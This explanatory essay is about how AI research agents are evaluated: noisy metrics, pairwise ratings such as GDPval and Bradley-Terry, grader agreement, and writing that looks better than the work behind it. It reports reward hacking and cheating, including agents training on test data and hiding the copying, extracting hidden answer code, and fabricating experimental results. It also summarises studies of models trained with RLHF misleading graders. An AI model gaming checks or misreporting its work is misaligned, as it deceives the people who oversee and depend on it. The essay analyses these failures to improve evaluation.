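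The evidence for carry-over is thus better here than for PostTrainBench or the training-code task, but it weakens as the setting becomes less like the original. In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), agents improved several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. Using several metrics makes it harder for an agent to succeed through a quirk of one, but the agent can still target any metric it can see.

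### Luck and noise

An agent that tries many things and keeps the best will overstate its progress even if it follows every rule. Suppose it trains 100 equally good versions of a model, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 5 points too high on average. With ten versions, the excess is about 3 points.

In an extreme case reported by Wen and colleagues, an agent trained models from many random starting points, kept the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. The team acknowledges that unlimited submissions effectively turned its test set into a validation set, which is data that researchers use to choose between versions. The remedy is to score the winner again on data that wasn't used to choose it. Limiting submissions helped much less, because it suppressed such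 tactics only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

Evaluators who run one agent several times must choose whether to report the average score or the best one. If nine runs score 0.2 and one scores 1.1, the average is 0.29 and the best is 1.1. The average is the better guide to what a single run would produce. The best score is a fair guide to what someone could get by paying for ten runs and keeping one, provided a fresh measurement confirms it.

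Random error can also obscure the differences among leading agents. On PostTrainBench, the agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 averaged 23.2% and 21.4% over three runs each, with standard deviations of 1.8 and 2.4 points. The 1.8-point difference has a standard error of about 1.7, so the runs don't show which agent is better.

The logarithmic scale can magnify the effect of noise on the best scores. In the running-time example, a clock that reads 5 seconds too high lowers the logarithmic score by about 0.04 at 100 seconds but by 0.29 at 10 seconds. The linear scale avoids this but puts the best results close together, so a real halving of the time from 25 seconds to 12.5 adds only 0.04 to the score.

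### Raising the number by other means

A program that computes a metric can't tell how the agent raised it. In the weak-to-strong study, the agents were supposed to get the most out of a weak model's labels, but they found several ways to raise the score without doing so:

- On maths, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the weak model and pick that answer.
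- On programming, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge and read off whether it worked.
- Agents changed one prediction at a time and resubmitted, and the change in the score revealed the correct label.

The team had tried to remove such loopholes in advance but predicted none of these. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified such entries. Testing on somewhat different data was not a reliable safeguard, because shortcuts that exploited patterns in the maths and programming data also worked on the harder or newer problems the team had set aside. The team therefore recommends testing on entirely new datasets. The 0.94 on maths is more convincing because agents that developed the method on chat data are unlikely to have built it around a quirk of maths problems.

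PostTrainBench had similar trouble with cheating. Rank and colleagues used a model to check each run's code for it, and gave flagged runs the score the base model had before post-training. An audit of the newer agents produced 23 flags for training on test material. Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, received 12 of them in 84 runs. In one run it changed the names of functions copied from the test, which looks like an attempt to hide the copying.

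Other cases are harder to classify. BFCL's public files include a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four raw models on it. That could have been an honest mistake. The same agent produced the 89% on BFCL that beat Google's version. The judge evidently didn't flag that run, but the result still deserves some caution.

Opus 4.6 also studied which BFCL questions its model got wrong and generated training data aimed at those failures. The audit counted this as contamination, although the agent had been told to maximise the score and was allowed to query the benchmark. A score that seems to need no grader can therefore depend on one to decide what counts as cheating. Here the grader was a model, and Rank and colleagues acknowledge that its decision may have been wrong in either direction.

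#### How one rule can decide the result

How evaluators treat cheating can affect an agent's score more than anything the agent does honestly. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. These software tasks have success criteria rather than continuous scores, but an agent can exploit either. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

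| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same runs. Counting cheating as failure may understate the ability of an agent that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

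METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. Evaluators who report a continuous score after excluding some runs should likewise publish the result under each plausible exclusion rule, so that readers can see how much the score depends on the rule.

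### How open-ended the work is

*When AI builds itself* describes the weak-to-strong study as Claude running an "open-ended research project" from start to finish. Wen and colleagues call the same task "outcome-gradable", and Kirgis and colleagues list it among tasks with an automatic verifier. The work was open-ended in that the agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed their own experiments, and succeeded with ideas that the researchers had expected to fail. But people had chosen the problem and defined success, and the agents could find out within hours whether an idea had worked.

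People also helped with the method by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. PostTrainBench gave no such directions, and its agents explored little. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of tasks. A high score doesn't guarantee that an agent's method is original, even when the task leaves the method open.

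Wen and colleagues question whether agents need good judgment about which ideas to pursue if they can test a wide enough variety. Anthropic adds that most AI progress is incremental, as researchers scale something up, find what breaks and fix it. These arguments are strongest where a trustworthy metric already exists and experiments take few resources. Where no such metric exists, someone has to invent one first, which Wen and colleagues expect to become the main bottleneck.

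Shadow evaluations test more of this because the agent must decide what would count as an answer. Evaluators could also make a continuous score more demanding by telling the agent the goal without giving it access to the final metric. The agent would then have to devise its own measure of progress, and a poor measure would lower its score.

Developers can also prepare agents for a public metric. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raise PostTrainBench scores by adding structure to the agent's workflow. RSI-Dojo generates post-training tasks in bulk for training agents, so a higher score may be weaker evidence of how they handle a kind of research they haven't practised.

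## Pairwise comparison

A continuous score needs a metric, and nobody has found one for the quality of a legal memo or a sales presentation. A judge comparing two memos can still decide which is better, and evaluators can build a score from many such decisions.

### Choosing instead of marking

Suppose two editors score reports out of five. One rarely gives more than a 3 and the other rarely gives less than a 4, so their scores differ on almost every report. They may still prefer the same report whenever they compare two, because an editor's strictness affects both reports equally.

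Comparing an agent's output with a professional's also provides the human baseline that the shadow evaluations lacked, because the same grader judges both on the same task. Pairwise comparison has no fixed top score, so once agents routinely beat the professional, evaluators can use a stronger model's work as the baseline instead.

Pairwise comparison doesn't show whether either output meets an absolute standard. If the graders of the TabPFN question had only compared the two agents' papers, one would have won, although neither was close to publishable. It also doesn't record how much better the winner was. A win for a tidier chart counts as much as a win over an output that gave a dangerous diagnosis.

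### How GDPval works

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) is the best-known use of pairwise comparison on professional work. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Among occupations in those sectors whose work is at least 60% digital, it selected those with the highest total wages.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own past work into tasks. Each task includes a request, a professional's finished work, and often reference files. At least three people reviewed every task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation. The median published task takes a professional five hours.

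Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one open task for a touring band's sound technician, who must draw a one-page stage plan showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. A program could check the lists, but a venue's crew also needs a drawing they can follow at a glance.

To grade the open subset, experts in the relevant occupation saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They ranked the work and explained their choices. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

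The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but left the content unchanged, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have recognised some models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

#### Results at launch and since

Claude Opus 4.1 was the best of the seven models at launch in 2025. The experts rated its work as better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. A single preference combines these qualities, so the overall ranking doesn't show which model is best for a client who cares mainly about correct figures.

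Those results are now out of date. A 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, also titled *GDPval*, reports several newer models above 50% and the best at roughly 74%, again counting ties.

Work that lost to the professional's was often still acceptable. OpenAI asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and their most common rating of the model's work was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic. In about another 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the professional's.

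A win doesn't guarantee usable work either, because the professional's version may also have been poor. Patwardhan and colleagues don't account for that possibility when they estimate how much time and money models could save. They also leave out catastrophic mistakes, which could outweigh many small savings in a field such as medicine.

GDPval's tasks are open-ended in what counts as a good answer, but the requests are precise. Experts rated 89% of the requests well specified, and the agent gets one attempt and can't ask questions. When OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Models also won less often on tasks that take people longer. A 74% score on GDPval is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would do on a six-day project in which it has to decide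 what to work on.

### Turning comparisons into ratings

With 20 agents there are 190 possible pairs, and comparing every pair on every task would take far too long. The *Bradley-Terry model* lets evaluators compare only some of them. It gives each agent one number, a rating, and assumes that the difference between two ratings determines how often one agent beats the other. Many leaderboards write it on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

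P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Since 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 0.56), or 64%.

| Rating lead | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The model multiplies odds. If A beats B three times for every loss, and B beats C twice for every loss, it predicts that A will beat C six times for every loss, or 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. A program searches for the ratings that make the recorded results most probable. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged, so evaluators fix one agent's rating as an anchor.

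#### Ties

The formula does not account for ties, and evaluators handle them in different ways. Suppose an agent wins 40% of its comparisons with a professional, ties 20% and loses 40%, so the two are level. Counting only wins gives the agent a score of 40%, counting each tie as half a win gives 50%, and counting ties as wins gives 60%.

GDPval's headline figures count ties as wins, so an agent that is level with the professional scores above 50% whenever there are any ties. This makes the 50% line on the 2026 poster a slightly generous definition of parity. If a tenth of the top model's comparisons were ties, counting each tie as half a win would lower its score from 74% to 69%, which is still a clear lead.

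#### Preference cycles

Giving each agent a single rating ranks the agents in one order, but preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three experts rank reports A, B and C. The expert who cares most about accuracy ranks them A, B, C. The one who cares about presentation ranks them B, C, A, and the one who wants brevity ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three experts prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

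The group has no best report even though each expert's preferences are consistent. If the same pattern held across many tasks, a Bradley-Terry fit would give all three agents equal ratings and predict that every match is even, although each agent beats one rival two times out of three. Evaluators can detect this mismatch by publishing the observed win rate for each pair of agents beside the rate that the ratings predict.

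#### Ratings that depend on the other agents

Adding a new opponent can also change the rating gap between two agents that haven't changed. Say that agents A and B each win half of their 100 comparisons with each other, so their ratings are equal. Agent C then joins and is compared 100 times with each. A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 90%, perhaps because C shares A's strengths.

No set of ratings fits all three results. The best-fitting ratings put B about 77 points ahead of A and predict that B will beat A 61% of the time, although the two split their matches evenly. The gap between two agents' ratings therefore depends partly on which other agents the evaluators included.

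### How far the graders agree

GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues define agreement so that a near miss gets partial credit. Each grader's verdict is a score of 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between scores H and A is:

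agreement = average of 1 − |H − A|

Matching verdicts count as 1, opposite verdicts as 0, and a tie paired with a win or a loss as 0.5. To measure agreement between experts, the team averaged these scores over all pairs of experts who had graded the same piece of work, then over the pieces of work. The unrounded agreement rates are 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between the automated grader and experts.

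These figures look less impressive given how well a grader could score without evaluating the work. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score 50% on decisive verdicts and 100% on ties, so at least 50% overall. Chance agreement is even higher for weak models because they rarely win. In OpenAI's cost analysis, experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's only 12.5% of the time. Leaving ties aside, a grader that picked GPT-4o at random at that same rate would agree with the experts 78% of the time.

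Patwardhan and colleagues find higher agreement on less capable models, which they attribute to those models' work being easier to tell apart from a professional's and less likely to win. Correcting for chance would have made the 71% easier to interpret. They argue that Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are less directly applicable because the three possible scores have an order, but both statistics have versions for ordered scores.

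The automated grader, which runs on GPT-5, agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to models' tendency to favour their own output. The grader also has no internet access and can run only Python code. OpenAI marks 12 of the 220 open tasks as ungradable for reasons like these, and still recommends human experts as the main grading method.

#### How accurate each grader is

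Agreement doesn't show how often a grader is right, but a simplified model gives a rough idea. Assume that one output is really better in every pair, that there are no ties, and that every expert picks the better one with the same probability *q*, independently of the others. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

The solution is q ≈ 0.82, so each expert is right about 82% of the time. The automated grader, with accuracy *a*, agrees with an expert if both are right or both are wrong:

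0.82 × a + 0.18 × (1 − a) = 0.66

This gives a = 0.48 / 0.64, or about 75%. The five-point gap in agreement corresponds to a seven-point gap in accuracy, because the experts' own mistakes make the gap in agreement smaller.

These errors pull win rates towards 50%. The formula for a model grader's observed pass rate applies here too, with sensitivity and specificity both equal to the expert's accuracy. If an agent deserves to win 80% of the time, the recorded win rate is:

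0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.69

The true 80% therefore shows up as about 69%, and with the automated grader as about 65%:

| True win rate | Recorded by experts | Recorded by the automated grader |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 69% | 65% |
| 90% | 76% | 70% |
| 100% | 82% | 75% |

A true lead of 241 Elo points appears as about 140 when the experts judge and about 110 when the automated grader does. Once an agent is far ahead, further progress barely changes its recorded win rate, so a real improvement can look like a plateau.

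Averaging more verdicts only gives a more precise estimate of 69%. A majority vote among three experts on each comparison does help, because under the same assumptions it is right about 92% of the time, which raises the recorded win rate to 75%.

The assumptions are crude. If experts were right 82% of the time on every pair, no agent could have a recorded win rate below 18%, but GPT-4o's was 12.5%. Ties may explain part of the gap, but experts are probably also more accurate when one output is much worse. They would then be less than 82% accurate on close pairs, which matter most for ranking the leading agents.

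The model also treats every disagreement as a mistake. Two lawyers may prefer different memos because their clients want different things. If 69% of lawyers prefer the agent's memo for reasons like that, then 69% is the right answer, and adjusting it to 80% would make it less accurate. Reading the experts' written justifications would help evaluators tell errors from differences in preference.

### GDPval with model judges

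Expert comparisons are slow, so the most frequently updated GDPval scores come from model judges. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives agents the 220 open tasks, along with web search, a computer to run code on and up to 250 turns. Model judges then compare one agent's work with another's.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a panel of three judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. A randomly chosen judge decides each comparison, and the two submissions are presented in random order to offset position bias. Early matches cover a wide range of opponents. Later matches mostly pair agents with similar ratings, since a match between a strong agent and a weak one gives little information.

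This arrangement spreads any favouritism across three model families, but each comparison has only one judge, so no majority vote can correct a judge's mistake. Gemini judges every comparison that involves audio or video, so the judging on those tasks isn't spread across model families.

Artificial Analysis now fits its ratings with *Crowd-BT*, a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for judges' errors. In its usual form, a judge of quality η reports the better-rated agent's win with probability:

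η × P(A beats B) + (1 − η) × P(B beats A)

This is the same calculation that turned 80% into 69%, and fitting it to the results recovers the larger gap. How much the gap widens depends on the estimate of η, which Artificial Analysis derives from past judgments. The change moved the scores but left the order largely the same, as one would expect. The methodology still describes the final score as a plain Bradley-Terry rating with ties counted as half-wins, so it isn't entirely clear how this calculation fits in.

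In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' table. The last column below applies the Elo formula to the published ratings:

| Agent (effort setting) | Rating | 95% interval | Opus 5.5 (max) predicted to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 1866 | 1840–1892 | – |
| Muse Wonder Full (max) | 1857 | 1832–1882 | 51% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | 1829–1883 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 1838 | 1815–1861 | 54% |
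| Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh) | 1836 | 1814–1858 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1830 | 1803–1857 | 55% |
| Qwen4 Max | 1809 | 1785–1833 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 (max), in 15th place | 1730 | 1712–1748 | 69% |

The intervals of the next five entries all overlap the leader's, so the order at the top could easily change if Artificial Analysis ran the comparisons again. The intervals cover only sampling error, not any preference that all three judges share, such as one for longer or better-formatted work. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a different leaderboard that adjusts its Bradley-Terry ratings for such features.

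#### What the ratings leave out

These ratings are relative to an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose rating is fixed at 1600, so they don't give a win rate against professionals. Opus 5.5's rating of 1866 means it should beat that model about 82% of the time. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the judge panel in June, it instead set human performance at 1000, so readers could convert any rating into a predicted win rate against people.

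Changes of scale also make trends easy to misread. In early June, before the reset, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first, at 1890. A chart that joined the old and new leaderboards would make the best agent appear to get slightly worse between June and November. To measure progress, evaluators need to rate old and new agents on one scale, with the same judges.

A model can also get a lower rating for reasons other than ability. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was rated about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which corresponds to Astra winning about 44% of matches between the two. Astra used 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Opus 5. It may have done worse because it stopped too early, but the ratings alone can't show whether it would have caught up if it had worked longer.

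### Comparing the next step in research

Evaluators can compare single decisions as well as finished work. Anthropic has done this for deciding what to try next in an investigation, a skill that the shadow evaluations found lacking. In the main result, next steps proposed by Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human researcher's 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

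The comparison used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic found a point where the researcher chose a direction that sent the work off course before it recovered. Anthropic then showed each model only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

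There were 129 such moments, all of them chosen because the person's decision had room for improvement. Anthropic says plainly that this isn't a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgment. The selection can make a large difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose a person and a model are equally good, and each independently picks a good step 70% of the time. The judge always prefers a good step to a bad one and tosses a coin if both are equally good or bad:

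| Moments | Share of all moments | Model judged better |
|---|---|---|
| Person chose a bad step | 30% | 85% |
| Person chose a good step | 70% | 35% |
| All moments | 100% | 50% |

An evaluator who looked only at the person's bad steps would find the model winning 85% of the time, even though it was no better than the person. The real advantage from this selection is probably smaller, because a moment that misleads a researcher may also mislead a model. But a win rate just above 50% on these moments doesn't mean the model has matched the researchers.

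Anthropic also tested 127 moments at which the person's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the 64% rate held for all detours and the 20% rate for all other research decisions, the judge would prefer the model's suggestions more than half the time only if more than 68% of the researchers' decisions were detours, which seems unlikely. This is a rough calculation, since the 20% isn't specific to Mythos Preview and many ordinary decisions would fit into neither group.

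The second test was meant to check the judge for bias. It rules out a judge that always prefers Claude's ideas, but not one with a milder preference, because a judge that favoured Claude in close cases could still recognise most of the strong human moves.

Another problem is that the judge knew how the session ended. It had seen the researcher's step lead to a detour, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which could have wasted just as much time. The "human" choices also weren't purely human, since the researchers were already working with Claude.

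The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because every model faced the same moments and any advantage from how those moments were chosen applied to every model. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about eight or nine points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Random mistakes by the judge would make the gain look smaller. The gain could look larger if the judge favoured reasoning like its own and the newer model reasoned more like the judge than the older one did.

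To test more fairly whether Claude matches researchers, evaluators could choose moments at random, before anyone knows how they turned out, and have experts compare Claude's suggestion with the researcher's without knowing who made which. For some moments, evaluators could also follow both suggestions and see which leads to the answer sooner. This would take much more work, but evaluators would no longer have to rely on a judge's guess about how the untried suggestion would have turned out.

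## Work that looks better than it is

A judge who hasn't seen an idea tried has to guess how it would turn out, and good writing can sway that guess. Graders of finished work face the same problem when they don't have time to check it properly. An expert can read a research paper in an hour or two, but may need days to go through the code and repeat the experiments. Graders therefore rely on surface quality, meaning features they can see without checking the work, such as length, formatting, fluency and confidence.

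Good writing is often a useful sign that human work is sound, because it is hard to write a coherent, detailed paper about experiments without having done them. Suppose half of all reports are sound, and that 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones are well written. A well-written report is then 80% likely to be sound. Now suppose agents write well whether or not their work is sound, so that the figures become 95% and 90%. A well-written report is then only 51% likely to be sound, so equally careful graders can learn little from the quality of the writing.

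Training on graders' approval can cause this change, because it strengthens whatever wins approval, whether that is better work or better presentation.

### Polish, unsupported claims and fabrication

*Harmless polish*, such as headings and a neat chart added to a correct analysis, improves the reader's impression without misrepresenting anything. It can still distort a comparison, because a grader may prefer the polished report to a plainer one that is equally correct.

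An *unsupported claim* is based on experiments that took place but don't justify it. For example, the TabPFN agent in the shadow evaluations tested a few signals and concluded that no signal could work. A careful expert can often spot such a claim from the paper alone.

A *fabricated result* has no real evidence behind it. The reasoning in a paper that reports one may be faultless, so the grader has to check the code, the data or the logs.

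One piece of work can combine these faults. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe a model that wrongly answered that redirecting money to open-access journals would increase publishers' funds. It supported this answer with invented statistics about how much open access would add to the British and Australian economies. A human grader agreed with the answer, citing the statistics. Even if the statistics had been real, they wouldn't have shown that publishers would gain.

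### Research ideas before and after testing

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how much expert opinions of research ideas change once somebody carries the ideas out. In an earlier study, experts had rated proposals for language-processing research, some written by people and some by an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the new study, 43 researchers each received a random idea from their preferred topics without learning who had written it. Nineteen got human ideas and 24 got AI ideas.

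The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours each on average. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, read the resulting papers and code. The average scores, out of 10, were:

| | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
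| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas started ahead on every measure and finished behind. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, but the final differences between the groups are not statistically significant when each idea counts once. Several become significant when each review counts separately, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas' apparent advantage disappeared, but not that the human ideas were better.

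Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper for any conference if the experiments succeeded, but admitted they might not. Reviewers of the finished projects could see weak results, missing comparisons with earlier methods and high running costs.

Some AI proposals also earned credit for work that was too expensive to do. One promised to recruit native speakers of several languages to rate a model's output, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a model grader instead, and a later reviewer complained about the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped planned human evaluations from six AI ideas but from no human ideas. Excluding those six ideas didn't change the main findings.

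Researchers spent about 19 fewer hours on AI ideas than on human ones, which may have hurt the results, though reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good and equally faithful to the original ideas. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the model that wrote the AI ideas is now old, so the size of the drop may not apply to current models.

The broader lesson for graders, which is more likely to last, is that scores given before a test can be a poor guide to scores given after it. In most cases the two were only weakly correlated. For excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative, so the ideas that most excited reviewers before the test tended to score lower afterwards.

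### Fabricated experiments

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop with model judges in *MLR-Bench*. They had models write research proposals on 201 topics from machine-learning workshops. The judges gave proposals by o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 7.8 and 7.9 out of 10 for soundness. When the same three models turned ten of the topics into finished papers, with a coding agent running the experiments, the papers scored between 3.4 and 4.1. The two stages used different rubrics, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

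Fabrication was a major reason for the low scores. In eight of ten tasks, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code reported results that came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of the experiments it described. Chen and colleagues give this as 80%, but with ten tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. The team picked the tasks by hand. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the figure describes one system from 2025.

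The logs show that when a program crashed or some software was missing, the agent fabricated plausible results and carried on to the end, even if its instructions forbade this. People who fabricate data usually have something to gain from a particular finding. The agent seems to have done it simply because its task was to deliver results and inventing them was an available way to finish.

The papers nevertheless read well, with an average clarity score of 7.6. Human reviewers caught some of the invented results because the numbers were implausible. One reviewer pointed out that random sampling should have scored about 0.5, whereas the paper reported 0.65. The model judges, which could also inspect the code and logs, caught more cases. Their average soundness score was 3.7, compared with 4.4 from the human reviewers.

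Chen and colleagues also compared the gap between the judges' scores and a human reviewer's with the gap between two human reviewers' scores, and found no significant difference. They take this as support for replacing human reviewers with the judges. But it is weak evidence of how well the judges detect fabrication, because the human reviewers worked mainly from the papers and missed some fabrication themselves. A judge that missed the same cases might have agreed with them even more closely.

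Newer agents may invent results outright much less often. In *Into the Unknown*, 114 of the 135 submissions failed on integrity, but only two presented hard-coded numbers as computed results. The two studies define their categories differently, so this comparison is rough. The more common faults in 2026 were claiming to have done work that wasn't finished and writing papers that didn't match the code. A grader could easily miss those in a quick reading too.

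### Training on approval

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare outputs, a *reward model* learns to predict their judgments, and the developers train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve bad work for superficial reasons, the reward model may learn to score such work highly.

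Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this training made wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a small model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. The team recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and didn't know whether the model had produced it before or after the training.

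| Task | Source of the training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Ratings of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Passages | General chat preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 30% | 48% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed.

The programming result shows that unpolished work can also mislead graders. In a pilot, graders had typically checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded the model for programs that passed the two easiest tests available. After training, its incorrect programs often passed every test the graders wrote. They were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so graders had to rely on tests even more. The graders spent slightly longer on these programs than on those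 written before training, but still made more mistakes.

A change like this can also make the correction for a grader's error rates inaccurate. Suppose a grader accepts 80% of good programs, and 20% of programs are good both before and after training. If the share of bad programs that the grader accepts rises from 30% to 48%, the observed pass rate rises from 40% to about 54%. An evaluator who corrects the new figure with the old error rates would estimate the true pass rate as (0.544 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.7 − 1), or about 49%, which is more than double the actual rate of 20%.

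#### A later check of the evidence

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found serious problems in the training. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models didn't see the passages at all. Training could therefore reward arguments that sounded good but couldn't reliably reward correct answers.

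Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used general chat preferences, this time with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it stayed around 50%. When they kept the newer model but shortened its passages again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to guessing. They report that "reward hacking" still disappeared, but they define it as accuracy falling while the reward rises. Wen, Zhong and colleagues' claim requires only that approval rises without a matching gain in accuracy, so the second run is weaker evidence against it than the first.

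The original study's first author defended limiting the reward model's information as a deliberate choice, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, and that the paper never mentioned the restriction. They didn't repeat the human grading or retrain the models in the other two settings. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

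The 2024 figures are therefore a poor estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The human graders did accept more wrong answers, but the models that gave them had been trained largely without what they needed to answer correctly. A similar problem can arise in open-ended work, where a grader who sees only the final report may also lack the evidence needed to reward correctness.

### Honest papers that were badly written

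The shadow evaluations suggest that agents don't always produce attractive but dishonest work. The experts found the papers badly written, and an AI reviewer complained about 40 lines of caveats written to rebut imaginary critics.

Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had saved, and found no significant misrepresentation of experiments or data. The agents started with more marketable claims and abandoned them when the results were negative. In the TabPFN run, a new experiment briefly seemed to reverse the disappointing finding, but the agent checked the statistics, found an error, and dropped the better result.

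Subagents invented or misreported results five times. The main agent, which had been told to double-check the subagents' work, caught all five before the final drafts. Before the runs, four of eleven collaborators expected an agent to misreport or lie about an experiment, and seven expected it to select favourable results.

This is encouraging, but it comes from very few runs, and the team was looking specifically for deception. Some collaborators thought that settling too early on a negative result was similar to gaming the task. The agents had also answered serious criticisms with caveats instead of better experiments. Caveats can make a weak study honest, but they don't make it stronger, and a hurried grader may mistake them for rigour.

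Poor presentation can also cause a grader to undervalue good work. A paper's main result may be correct but get no credit if the paper is so badly organised that the grader can't find it. Removing the influence of presentation should therefore raise some grades and lower others.

### Length and style

A paper by Wen, Zhong and colleagues cites earlier studies in which people sometimes approved flawed answers for being assertive, flattering or long. Model graders can learn to do the same. In another study the paper describes, a language model produced longer but worse replies after it was trained against a reward model based on votes from a question-and-answer site.

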